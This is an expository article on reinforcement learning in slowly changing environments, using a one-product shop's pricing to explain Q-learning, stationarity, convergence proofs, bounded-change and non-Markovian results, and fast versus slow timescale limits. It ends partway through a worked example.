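# Reinforcement learning in environments that slowly change

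## What does a reinforcement learner assume about its environment?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, repeatedly chooses an action, receives a number that scores the outcome (the reward), and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward over time. Engineers have applied it to traffic signals, stock control, robotics, recommender systems and pricing. Most of its theory assumes that the rules linking actions to outcomes stay the same while the agent learns them, but in applications they often change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) gives the example of a road junction where an agent sets the length of the green lights. The inflow of cars varies with the time of day and with events in the city, so the same timing produces different queues.

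### A shop as a Markov decision process

Take a shop that sells one product and sets its price each morning at €4, €5 or €6. The price is the action and the day's takings are the reward. The state is the description of the situation on which the agent bases its choice, here simply whether the shelf is full or low at opening time. On a day that starts with a full shelf,

expected sales = taste − 10 × price,

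where "taste" is a number for how much customers want the product. Heavy sales tend to leave the shelf bare, so let the chance of a low shelf the next morning be expected sales divided by 100. A low shelf holds 20 items, which sell at any of the three prices, and a delivery refills it overnight. For the moment taste stays at 100.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and an average reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. With a full shelf and a price of €5, the shop takes €250 on average and finds a low shelf the next morning with probability 0.5, whatever it charged last week. Economists who study pricing algorithms use the same kind of set-up. For example, *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic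 Pricing* (2026) divides the range of feasible prices into equally spaced points and includes the previous period's prices and a demand signal in the state.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "€5 when the shelf is full, €6 when it is low". The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k days away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a euro due in ten days is worth about 35 cents today.

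The action with the highest immediate reward can differ from the one with the highest value. If taste were 105, a price of €5 would bring in €275 on a full-shelf day, while €6 would bring in €270. But always charging €6 would have a higher value than always charging €5 (about 2,268 compared with 2,237), because slower sales make a bare shelf less likely the next day.

### The Q-learning update

The agent starts out knowing neither P nor R. Q-learning, an algorithm from Watkins's work of 1989 for which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave a full convergence proof, manages without estimating either. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. Each day changes one entry:

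Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the state that followed, and max_b Q(s′, b) is the table's highest entry for s′ over all actions b. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate, based on the day's experience, and the old entry. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference that the update adds to the old entry.

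Suppose the entry for a full shelf and €5 is 2,000. The shop takes €270, the shelf is low the next morning, and the best entry for a low shelf is 1,900. That day's estimate is therefore 270 + 0.9 × 1,900 = 1,980. With α = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way from 2,000 to 1,980, to 1,998.

An entry changes only when the agent tries that action in that state. An agent that always picked the action with the highest entry might never find out that it had underrated another price, so it must sometimes explore by choosing actions that look worse. Commonly, the agent picks a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest entry otherwise. Watkins and Dayan's guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

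### What stationarity means, and how a hidden factor breaks it

Watkins and Dayan's guarantee also assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning that the transition probabilities P and rewards R do not vary over time. Padakandla states this assumption explicitly, but it is easy to miss in Watkins and Dayan's notation, where the mean reward depends "only on the state and action" and the transition probabilities have no time index.

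Now suppose taste falls steadily from 120 at the start of January to 80 at the end of December, and the shop cannot measure it. Each cell below gives the average takings for a full shelf, followed by the chance of a low shelf the next morning.

| Taste | €4 | €5 | €6 | Best price, if taste stayed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (January) | €320, 80% | €350, 70% | €360, 60% | €6 |
| 100 (midsummer) | €240, 60% | €250, 50% | €240, 40% | €5 |
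| 80 (December) | €160, 40% | €150, 30% | €120, 20% | €4 |

The agent records the same state and action in January and December, but receives €350 in one month and €150 in the other. Taste is a hidden factor that affects both rewards and transitions, but the agent does not observe it. The best action changes as taste changes. If a shop settled on a price of €6 in January and still charged it in December, and taste then stayed at 80, the shop would lose about a fifth of the value it could have obtained starting from a full shelf.

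With linear demand, the price that maximises a single day's takings is the product's appeal divided by twice the customers' price sensitivity (Jiang and Zhao, 2026, *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing*). In the shop, this is taste divided by 20, which gives €6, €5 and €4 for the three rows. Jiang and Zhao write that most research on dynamic pricing holds appeal and price sensitivity fixed, which can be reasonable over a short horizon.

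Drift also distorts comparisons between actions, because the shop can post only one price a day. Suppose it takes €270 at a price of €6 when taste is 105, and €250 at €5 about six weeks later, when taste is 100. The higher price looks better by €20 a day, but at a taste of 100 it would have brought in only €240. Some of the apparent effect of the price comes from the change in taste, and the shop cannot tell how much from its revenue alone. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-way tension for the seller between learning, earning and adapting as conditions change.

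### Counting the hidden factor as part of the state

Whether the shop's environment changes depends on what the state includes. Suppose that taste moves up or down by a point each day, with probabilities that depend only on its present level, and that it always stays between 80 and 120. Then the system made up of shelf and taste is stationary, because the same shelf, taste and price today give the same probabilities for tomorrow's shelf and taste in every month. The rules seem to change only to an agent that sees the shelf but not the taste.

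Theorists call a system of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the full state. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates it with an online shop that must make decisions based on observable quantities such as the items in a customer's basket. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of agents that keep learning for as long as they operate, states that any MDP whose rewards or transitions vary with time becomes a stationary POMDP once the unobserved time variable is added to the state, and that any POMDP can be treated as a non-stationary MDP.

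Non-stationarity can therefore depend on what the agent observes. If the shop could observe taste directly, it could include taste in the state. Its table would grow from 6 entries to 246 (two shelf levels, 41 taste levels and three prices), and ordinary Q-learning would apply. This works because taste keeps returning to earlier levels. In the version where taste falls once from 120 to 80, the natural variable to add is the date, which never repeats. The enlarged system is formally stationary, but the agent can't learn by repetition because it would visit each entry at most once, while the convergence proof requires infinitely many visits.

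Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, using the example of automated healthcare. Decades of treatment data could be joined into a single long episode of one enormous POMDP, but the standard methods for endless episodes require that every state can always recur, and a past year cannot. They instead assume higher-order stationarity, meaning that the environment changes but the way it changes is fixed. Some assumption of this sort is necessary because, as *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* points out, if the rules may change arbitrarily, past experience carries no consistent signal and learning is impossible. The POMDP view is still useful in theory, since the larger system can have well-defined long-run behaviour even where the visible part has none, but the agent must still infer today's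 taste from past sales, which is a separate problem.

An agent can benefit from continuing to adjust even when its environment does not change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, by Sutton, Koop and Silver, gives examples of stationary problems, including an application to computer Go, in which an algorithm that keeps tracking the currently best solution does better than one that converges.

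### Kinds of change

Change can be gradual or abrupt. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines gradual change with a standard Lipschitz condition, under which no reward or transition probability changes by more than a constant C times the elapsed time. In the shop, for example, average takings at €5 fall by about 55 cents a day. This kind of gradual change is called drift. The other common model is piecewise stationary, meaning that the rules stay fixed between isolated change points and jump at each one. Padakandla's formal model is of this type. Its two extremes are an ordinary MDP, which has no change points, and an environment whose rules change at every step.

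Sudden and gradual changes pose different problems for the agent, even when the total change is the same. If taste had dropped from 120 to 80 overnight on 1 July, all the data from before that date would be wrong and all the data after it right, and the agent would have to detect the break. When the drop takes a year, there is no break to detect, and every record is a little out of date, the older ones more so.

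Jiang and Zhao give real examples of both sudden and gradual changes in markets. The start of the Covid-19 pandemic and the attacks of September 11 shifted demand suddenly, while price sensitivity can vary over a product's life cycle and persistent inflation slowly changes what people will pay. Yang and colleagues instead use inflation as an example of a sudden shift. In mid-2022, a sharp rise led shoppers to cut back on discretionary goods, which hurt retailers such as Walmart. I see no contradiction, because whether a change counts as gradual depends on how fast it happens compared with how fast the seller can relearn.

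Environments can also change back. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through the history in their input while their internal parameters stay fixed, and classifies the field by what changes, how the change unfolds and how observable it is. It points out that old data can become stale or misleading, then useful again when earlier conditions return, which also applies to other kinds of agents. If taste fell every autumn and recovered every spring, last January's sales would be a better guide to this January than last October's.

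Environments also differ in what causes them to change. Chandak and colleagues call change passive when it comes only from outside, active when the agent's own past behaviour causes it, and hybrid when both do. A robot's motors are a hybrid case, because they corrode with age and also wear out faster if the robot drives them hard. In pricing, Yang and colleagues assume passive change, where the whole sequence of revenue functions is fixed in advance and the seller cannot influence it. *Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (2017) studies customers who judge a price against the prices they remember, so a long run of €4 days can make €6 look expensive. A rival shop can have a similar effect if it is learning too, because the rewards then change partly in response to the first shop's prices. If the rival follows a fixed policy, its behaviour averages out into fixed rewards.

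An action can change the environment without making it non-stationary. If a low price empties the shelf, the process is still an ordinary MDP, because the state includes the stock level and the rule connecting price to stock is fixed. Problems arise when an action changes something the state leaves out. A state that includes yesterday's price is enough if customers remember only that price, but not if they remember a whole season of prices.

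### Three durations

Most of the theory turns on how three lengths of time compare.

The **mixing time** is how long it takes for the starting state to have little effect on the state of the process. If taste stays at 100 and the full-shelf price at €5, a shelf that starts full has a 50% chance of being full the next morning, then 75%, 62.5% and so on, approaching two thirds. The influence of the starting state halves every day and is below one percentage point after a week. The mixing time matters because data gathered over a much longer period are close to a fair sample of long-run behaviour. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) notes that analyses of learning under a fixed policy typically rely on mixing arguments. An agent that keeps revising its policy also changes the process it samples from, which makes the analysis harder even in a stationary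 environment.

The **learning time** is roughly 1/α observations. Each new observation multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 1 − α, so at α = 0.1 an observation keeps about 35% of its original weight after ten more. These must be observations of the same state and action, so the number of days they take depends on how often that combination occurs. If the shop picks a random price on one day in ten and otherwise charges €5 when the shelf is full, ten full-shelf observations take about 16 days at €5 and about 450 days at €6.

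The last is **the time over which the hidden factor changes appreciably**. A natural test of whether a change is appreciable is whether it changes the best action. With γ = 0.9, €5 is the best full-shelf price while taste lies between about 86 and 101. At 40 points a year, taste crosses that range in roughly 140 days.

By these figures, the shop's drift is slow compared with the mixing time and the learning time for the price it usually charges, but fast compared with the learning time for the other prices. If taste is falling, the table's entries for these rarely used prices are too high, so the agent soon tries them and corrects the entries. If taste is rising, the entries are too low, and only random exploration can correct them. In the 140 days before €6 becomes the better price, the agent tries it with a full shelf about three times, and at α = 0.1 three updates close only about a quarter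 of the gap between the entry and its true value.

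## Where do the convergence proofs use stationarity, and what survives without it?

In a stationary MDP, Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values with probability one. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives a self-contained derivation, and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, verified a proof in Lean 4, a program that checks every logical step. The standard argument combines a map that moves any table closer to the correct one, noise that averages out, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. All three depend on the environment staying fixed.

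### One map and one correct table

The Bellman operator T turns one table of values into another:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

T computes each new entry as the average reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, using the best entry for that state in the old table. Suppose two tables differ by at most 1,000 in every entry. If we apply T to both and subtract the results, the rewards cancel. The best entries for each next state differ by at most 1,000, so their averages over next states do too. Multiplying by the discount factor γ = 0.9 leaves a difference of at most 900.

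A contraction is a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point. Here that point is Q*, the table that T leaves unchanged, and it holds the correct values. Applying T 22 times cuts any starting error at least tenfold.

This argument applies the same T every time, so it needs the same P and R every time. If they change, each moment t has its own operator T_t with its own fixed point Q*_t, and the table can end up far from all of these fixed points. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) gives an example with two contractions on the number line, both with factor 0.9, whose fixed points are 1 and −1. Starting from 0 and applying them in turn gives 1.9, then −3.6, then 5.1, and the values keep alternating in sign as their size grows towards 19. With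 small steps, the value in this example settles close to 0 because the two pulls nearly cancel.

### Noise and shrinking steps

The agent cannot apply T, because it knows neither P nor R. It has only one day's estimate, r + γ max_b Q(s′, b). Since P and R generate the next state and the reward, this estimate equals the entry of TQ plus noise whose average is zero, whatever happened before. The Q-learning update is therefore

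Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ (TQ)(s, a) + noise ]

The step sizes for each entry must satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, which come from the general theory of finding a solution through noisy measurements:

Σ α_n = ∞ and Σ α_n² < ∞

The step size α_n = 1/n, where n counts the visits to that entry, satisfies both. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is about 1.64. With these step sizes, an entry is the average of all the estimates the agent has collected for it.

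Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the agent's starting values eventually lose all their weight. If the steps were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, the starting values would always keep at least half their weight. The finite sum of the squared step sizes makes the noise die out. A constant α of 0.1 doesn't meet this condition, so a running average of independent observations keeps about 5% of the variance of a single observation, however long the run.

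Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, combine the parts of the proof in stages. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every entry is within 1,000 of Q*. Each estimate is then within 900 of the correct value on average. As the old entries lose weight and the noise averages out, all errors eventually fall below, say, 901. The estimates are then within 811 on average, and repeating the argument shows that the errors converge to zero. With α_n = 1/n, the stages can be extremely long. In the worst case, the remaining bias shrinks only like n^−(1−γ), so at γ = 0.9 halving it takes about 1,000 times as many updates.

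The proofs also rely on stationarity in their assumptions about the noise and the step sizes. If taste changes, a day's sales still give an unbiased estimate for that day's environment, but a biased one for any fixed environment. If taste keeps falling, the errors in recent estimates point in the same direction, so they don't cancel. Shrinking the steps also gives each new observation no more weight than the oldest one, which makes sense only if both come from the same environment.

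### How far a plain average falls behind

Suppose a target starts at zero and rises by 0.001 per step, without noise. After 10,000 steps the target is at 10, but the average of the observations is about 5. After 20,000 steps the target is at 20 and the average is about 10. More data do not help, because the average stays at about half the target's value however long the run lasts. A constant step size of 0.1 would keep the lag at 0.009, but if the observations were noisy, the estimate would never stop fluctuating.

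Q-learning can do much worse than this, because each estimate includes an entry that is itself out of date. Suppose an environment has one state and one action, its reward is the rising target, and γ = 0.9. If the reward stopped rising after 10,000 steps, the correct value would be 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. With α_n = 1/n, the entry is about 9 by then.

The shop from the previous section has the same problem, because its full-shelf takings at €5 fall from €350 to €150 over the year. If the shop charged €5 throughout, a plain average at the end of December would be about €245. The Robbins-Monro conditions still hold, but the estimate is about €95 too high.

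### Wobbling around a fixed model

Part of the guarantee survives if the environment stays close to some fixed one. Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, proved that Q-learning can then still find near-optimal policies. In Szita and colleagues' definition, rewards are fixed but the transition probabilities P_t may vary, provided there is a fixed "base" MDP with transitions P such that, for every state, action and time,

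Σ_s′ | P_t(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a) | ≤ ε

Here ε measures how far the environment strays and is unrelated to the exploration probability, which is also written ε. If a change in taste raises the chance of a low shelf from 50% to 51%, the chance of a full one falls from 50% to 49%, so the sum of the absolute changes is 0.02.

Let M be the difference between the highest and lowest entries of the base environment's Q*. Szita and colleagues show that, with probability one, the largest error in the table eventually stays within

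2γMε / (1 − γ)

or exceeds it by an amount that shrinks to zero. They compare two learners, one of which draws its next state from P and the other from P_t. The draws can be arranged so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε. When they disagree, the two estimates differ by at most γM, so the average damage per update is at most γMε. The remaining factor of 2/(1 − γ) covers the feedback through which an error in one entry contaminates the estimates for others.

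Csáji and Monostori also let the rewards change. In their (ε, δ)-MDP, the transitions differ from those of a base MDP by at most ε in the long run, and the rewards by at most δ. Any finite number of larger deviations is allowed, because the bounds apply only in the limit. They wanted to account for hidden factors that a model usually omits, such as workers' fatigue and the quality of materials on a production line, which both affect how long tasks take. Adding every such factor to the state would make the problem intractable, so they treat the factors' influence as a bounded disturbance.

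Their proof keeps the zero-mean noise and the Robbins-Monro step sizes but allows a different contraction at each step. It first bounds how far the correct values can move. Changing every reward by up to δ moves them by at most δ/(1 − γ), because the change recurs each day and the discounted sum of those days is 1/(1 − γ). A change of ε in the transitions moves them by at most

εγR_max / (1 − γ)²

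where R_max is the size of the largest reward in the base MDP. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a wrong transition can affect all the rewards that follow. An earlier version of this bound also grew with the number of states, which Csáji and Monostori removed by measuring the change in the whole distribution instead of its largest single entry.

If d is the sum of these two limits, the table ends up within 4d/(1 − γ) of the base environment's Q*. The error is again proportional to the deviation, but the constants depend heavily on γ:

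| Bound on the final error | General form | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szita and colleagues, transitions | 2γMε/(1 − γ) | 18 Mε | 198 Mε |
| Csáji and Monostori, transitions | 4γR_max ε/(1 − γ)³ | 3,600 R_max ε | 3,960,000 R_max ε |
| Csáji and Monostori, rewards | 4δ/(1 − γ)² | 400 δ | 40,000 δ |

In the shop, these constants matter more than the proportionality. If taste varies between 99 and 101, ε is 0.02, δ is €6 (one sale more or less at the highest price), and R_max is €250. Csáji and Monostori's bound is then €20,400, although the values are only about €2,100. If taste stayed at 101 instead of 100, the value of a full shelf would rise by only about €29.

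Szita and colleagues' bound is far tighter where it applies. If the transitions alone varied, it would be about €47, compared with €18,000 from the other formula. It uses the spread M, which is about €130 in the shop, because landing on the wrong shelf can cost no more than the difference in value between that shelf and the right one. But M can itself grow with 1/(1 − γ), so the advantage depends on the problem. Both theorems establish that small deviations cause small errors, but neither gives a practical estimate of their size.

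An error in the table may lead to little or no loss of reward. At a taste of 100, the full-shelf entries for €5 and €6 differ by less than €2, so a tiny error can reverse the choice, but a shop that then always charged €6 would lose less than 1% of its value. Csáji and Monostori quote a general bound on this loss. If the values are wrong by at most x, acting on them loses at most 2γx/(1 − γ), and for small enough x it loses nothing.

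### What the experiments on bounded change measured

Csáji and Monostori tested learning in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding ten mines. The reward was −5 for each step, −100 for hitting a mine and 100 for reaching the goal. The agent used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns the value of its current policy. At every step, the simulation redrew the probability of a random move and subtracted a random amount from the reward, each up to a limit. For each setting, they ran 10,000 episodes in each of 1,000 worlds.

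Without disturbance, the agent earned 55.5 per episode on average. Cost disturbances of up to 50 reduced this only to 42.7. When the probability of a random move varied between 0 and 0.5, earnings fell to 16.7, and when it varied between 0 and 1, the agent lost 46. Csáji and Monostori conclude that changes in transitions do more harm than changes in costs, probably because the agent loses control over where it goes.

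That is true of these worlds, but the experiment gives little evidence about slow change, because the simulation drew fresh disturbances at every step and the agent in effect faced a stationary problem. The cost disturbances averaged out to zero and only added noise. The probability of a random move, however, varied between 0 and 0.5 and so averaged 0.25, which makes the task harder even for an agent that knows everything about it. Part of the difference between the two kinds of disturbance therefore has nothing to do with learning.

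Their scheduling experiment is closer to a real change. A Q-learning system assigned a few dozen jobs to 20 resources, such as machines, and at a set moment a resource broke down or was added, or a job arrived or was cancelled. Continuing from the values learned before the change worked much better than starting from scratch. This fits the idea that a modest change shifts the correct values only a little, often by much less than the worst-case bounds allow.

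### Why the bounds do not cover unlimited drift

These theorems are stated entirely in terms of the base MDP, which is a fixed environment. If taste hovers around 100, an environment with taste fixed at 100 can serve as the base MDP. If rewards rise without limit, no fixed environment stays within a finite δ of them, so the theorems do not apply.

Drift over a limited range satisfies the definition, but the resulting bound is too large to be useful. To cover tastes from 80 to 120, the shop could take 100 as its base, with ε = 0.4 and δ = €120, which gives a bound of €408,000. Drift in the transition probabilities is always limited, because the sum in the definition cannot exceed 2, but a limit of 2 does not restrict the environment at all.

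The bounds also don't depend on how fast the environment changes. A taste that swings between 80 and 120 once in ten years has the same ε and δ as one that jumps between them daily, although an agent could track only the slow swing. The table approaches the values of the base environment rather than the present one, so it can be wrong for today even if its error is zero by the theorem's measure. Csáji and Monostori left drift for future work, and noted that it would have to be slow enough for the algorithm to follow.

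### When the observed state leaves something out

Another group of results assumes that the environment's long-run averages exist, rather than that it stays close to a base. An agent that sees the shelf but not taste has non-Markovian observations, meaning that past observations help predict the next one even given the current observation and action. For instance, a week of brisk sales suggests that taste is high and that today's sales will be brisk too.

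Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, separate the effect of this missing information from the rest of the Q-learning update. For the current state and action, the update contains the usual pull towards the Bellman target, zero-mean noise, and an offset:

offset = E[ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) | full history ] − E[ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) | current state and action ]

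Suppose taste alternates between long periods at 90 and at 110. Full-shelf takings at €5 are €200 when taste is 90 and €300 when it is 110, and they average about €250 overall. The reward part of the offset is therefore about −€50 for months and then about +€50 for months. In an MDP the offset is always zero, because the history adds no information once the current state and action are known.

If the process of observations and actions is stationary and ergodic, the offset averages to zero in the long run. Ergodic means that averages over one long run match the process's long-run probabilities. Chandak, Shah and colleagues prove that Q-learning then converges with probability one, provided the exploration policy is fixed and keeps trying every action in every state. It converges to the correct table for an averaged environment (explained in the next section).

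The time this cancellation takes is much less certain. Their finite-time bound includes the accumulated offset as an extra error that an MDP would not have. Their proof that this error becomes small assumes additional limits on how strongly the past influences the future. In the shop, cancellation would require many periods of high and low taste, which could take decades.

The limit can also differ from what an agent using the full history could achieve. If the history never changes the predicted distribution of the next observation by more than ε (in total variation, half the sum used earlier), and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two sets of values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.01 allows a difference of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Chandak, Shah and colleagues conclude that a designer should choose a state that predicts the next observation well. Kara and Yüksel object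 that a condition on every possible history is too strict for many partially observable problems, where the predictions are close only on average.

Kara and Yüksel prove convergence without assuming stationarity or the Markov property. They assume instead that, along the run, time averages involving the state, action, cost and next state converge, and that every state and action keeps a positive share of the visits. With α_n = 1/n, the accumulated noise in the proof is a time average, so it vanishes by assumption and the staged argument still works.

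Seasonal demand passes this test because its averages over many years converge, even though the environment keeps changing. Rewards that drift forever fail it, and a bounded disturbance can fail it too. For example, if taste spends one year at 90, two at 110, four at 90, eight at 110, and so on, the running average of full-shelf takings at €5 swings forever between roughly €230 and €265. This environment is an (ε, δ)-MDP but not an ergodic one, so the two families of results cover different cases.

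*Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also proves convergence for an environment that switches between modes, provided the agent meets every combination of state, action and mode infinitely often. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to problems in which the optimal action values depend only on the observed state, even if the transitions depend on more. This second result does not cover the shop, because its optimal action values also depend on taste.

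Even when learning converges, the limit can lead to poor decisions. If taste were 120 for half of each year and 80 for the other half, a shop could settle on €5, which is the wrong price in both halves. Chandak, Shah and colleagues describe analysing the case where the averages don't settle as a major open problem, except perhaps when the environment varies slowly enough for the agent to track it.

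### Environments that settle down

Full convergence to the correct values survives if the environment changes by less and less and approaches a final MDP. *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos, 2023) describes this case in systems where an upper agent sets goals for a lower one. While the lower agent is still learning, the same goal produces different results over time, because the results depend on the lower agent's policy, which the upper agent doesn't observe. Once that policy converges, the upper agent's transitions and rewards converge too.

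Their proof changes one line of the standard argument. Instead of shrinking the expected error by the factor γ, each update guarantees only

expected error of the new estimate ≤ γ × current error + c_t

where c_t reflects the distance between today's correct values and the final ones. Since c_t goes to zero, an existing theorem on stochastic processes still delivers convergence with probability one. The Robbins-Monro conditions remain in force, and the agent must keep visiting every state and action.

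For tables, Csáji and Monostori's bound already covers this case. An environment that approaches its base is exactly an (ε, δ)-MDP with ε = δ = 0, and the bound is then zero. *Reinforcement Learning in Convergently Non-Stationary Environments* (Carvalho, Santos and Melo, 2025) extends the result to Q-learning methods whose features also change during training. Features are the quantities a neural network computes from its input before it estimates values. The conditions, given in Santos, Carvalho and Melo's lecture *Introduction to MDPs and Reinforcement Learning II*, are that the features converge, that they do so on a slower timescale than the value estimates, and that regularisation, a penalty that restrains the weights, is strong enough to stabilise the updates.

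These results describe the limit, which can take a long time to approach. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) gives a theorem that includes a convergence rate, for environments whose deviation from a base MDP shrinks over time. The shop example shows why a rate matters. Suppose taste falls to 80 during the first year and then stays there, so the environment reaches its limit and stops changing. A plain average of full-shelf takings at €5 is about €95 too high at the end of that year, and still about €8 too high nine years later.

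## Why does separating the timescales make the problem well defined?

In an MDP, one policy is best from every starting state, so a learner has a definite target. When the rules keep changing, several policies could be called optimal. In the earlier example, where taste is 120 for half of each year and 80 for the other half, the best single price is €5, which brings in €250 on an average full-shelf day. A shop that can switch between €6 and €4 averages €260.

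Theorists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that the hidden factor changes either much faster or much slower than the agent learns. If it changes much faster, the agent in effect faces one averaged environment, where rewards and transition probabilities take their long-run average values. If it changes much slower, the agent faces a sequence of frozen environments, each with the hidden factor fixed at its current value. The averaged environment and each frozen environment are ordinary MDPs, so each has an optimal policy.

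### How far apart the candidates can be

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two hidden states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns R and moves the system to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leaves it where it is. The rewarding action differs between the two states. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are:

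| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the hidden state and acts on it | 10 |
| Alternates between the two actions | 8 at worst |
| Picks an action at random each time | 0 on average |
| Always takes the same action | −8 at best |

A table with one best action per observation can express only the last of these policies. Raising R can make the gaps arbitrarily large. Singh and colleagues also show that sometimes no fixed policy is best for every observation. In another of their examples, choosing one action more often raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another, so someone has to decide how to weigh the two values.

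### A learner facing payoffs that swap

A simpler example shows both limits and what lies between them. There are two actions, one paying 1 and the other 0, and the payoffs swap every P steps. After each step the learner sees what both actions paid, so it has no need to explore. It keeps an estimate d of the difference between them (action 1's payoff minus action 2's) and picks action 1 when d is positive. The true difference D is +1 or −1, and the update is

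d ← d + α(D − d)

While D = 1, each step multiplies the gap 1 − d by 1 − α, which is close to e^−α when α is small. After t steps the gap has shrunk by a factor of e^−αt. Once the pattern has settled, d swings between −m and m. It starts a period at −m with a gap of 1 + m, and ends it at m with a gap of 1 − m. Writing x = αP,

1 − m = (1 + m) e^−x, so m = (1 − e^−x)/(1 + e^−x) = tanh(x/2)

The learner picks the wrong action until d reaches zero, when the gap is exactly 1. This happens at the time t for which (1 + m)e^−αt = 1, or t = ln(1 + m)/α. Dividing by P gives the fraction of time it is wrong:

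wrong fraction = ln(1 + tanh(x/2)) / x

The learner remembers about 1/α observations, so x is the length of a period divided by the length of its memory. With α = 0.001:

| Steps between swaps (P) | x | Wrong choices after each swap | Wrong fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 49 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 380 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 693 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 693 | 0.007 |

In the bottom rows, the learner needs about 693 steps (ln 2 divided by α) to switch its preferred action, however long the period is. This delay matters less as the period grows, and the learner does almost as well as one that always takes the better action. In the top row, d never moves more than 0.05 from zero. The averaged environment gives a reward of 0.5 for either action, and the learner receives about that much.

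Neither limit describes the case x = 1 well. In the averaged environment the choice would make no difference, and in the frozen one the learner would always be right, but at x = 1 the learner is wrong 38% of the time.

The two actions are tied on average here, so the fast limit gives the learner no reason to prefer either one, but usually one action is better on average. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1.2 instead of 1 when it is the better one. Its average reward is then 0.6, compared with 0.5 for action 2. At x = 0.1, the estimate stays between about 0.045 and 0.155, so the learner always picks action 1. This is the best choice in the averaged environment, although an agent that knew when the swaps came would average 1.1 per step.

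The formula also relies on small steps and long periods. If α = 0.1 and the rewards swap at every step, x is again 0.1, but the learner chooses the wrong action every time. Its estimate always leans slightly towards the action that was just rewarded, which will give no reward on the next step. So when two actions are nearly tied, the averaged environment may describe the estimates well but the rewards earned badly, because small fluctuations in the estimates can correlate with the hidden factor.

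### Which average does the learner converge to?

*Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, by Amiri and Magnússon, gives an explicit formula for the fast limit. The environment switches between a finite number of modes, each with its own rewards R_e and transitions P_e. The modes follow a Markov chain that the agent neither sees nor influences, and they may differ from one another as much as one likes. If π(e) is the long-run share of time spent in mode e, the theorem states that Q-learning converges with probability one to the correct table for an MDP with

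R̄(s, a) = Σ_e π(e) R_e(s, a) and P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_e π(e) P_e(s′ | s, a)

The theorem requires Robbins-Monro step sizes and a suitable fixed exploration policy, in addition to the repeated visits to every combination of state, action and mode. Amiri and Magnússon also state that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, finds the best policy based on the visible state. They argue that no method is guaranteed to identify the mode from the data, which is partly why they recommend ordinary learning algorithms.

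The formula weights each mode by how common it is overall. But a visible state may occur more often in some modes than in others, and then the data for that state over-represent those modes.

To test this, let the payoffs from the previous example (1 and 0) swap with probability 0.01 at each step, and add a lamp that the agent can see. At the next step, the lamp will be green with probability 0.9 if action 1 has payoff 1 now, and red with probability 0.9 if action 2 does. The agent explores by choosing actions at random, and all the theorem's conditions hold.

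Each arrangement of payoffs holds half the time, so the formula gives both actions an average reward of 0.5 per step under either colour. At γ = 0.9, every entry in the table should converge to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

That is wrong. If the lamp is green, action 1 was paying one step ago with probability 0.9, and it is paying now with probability

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

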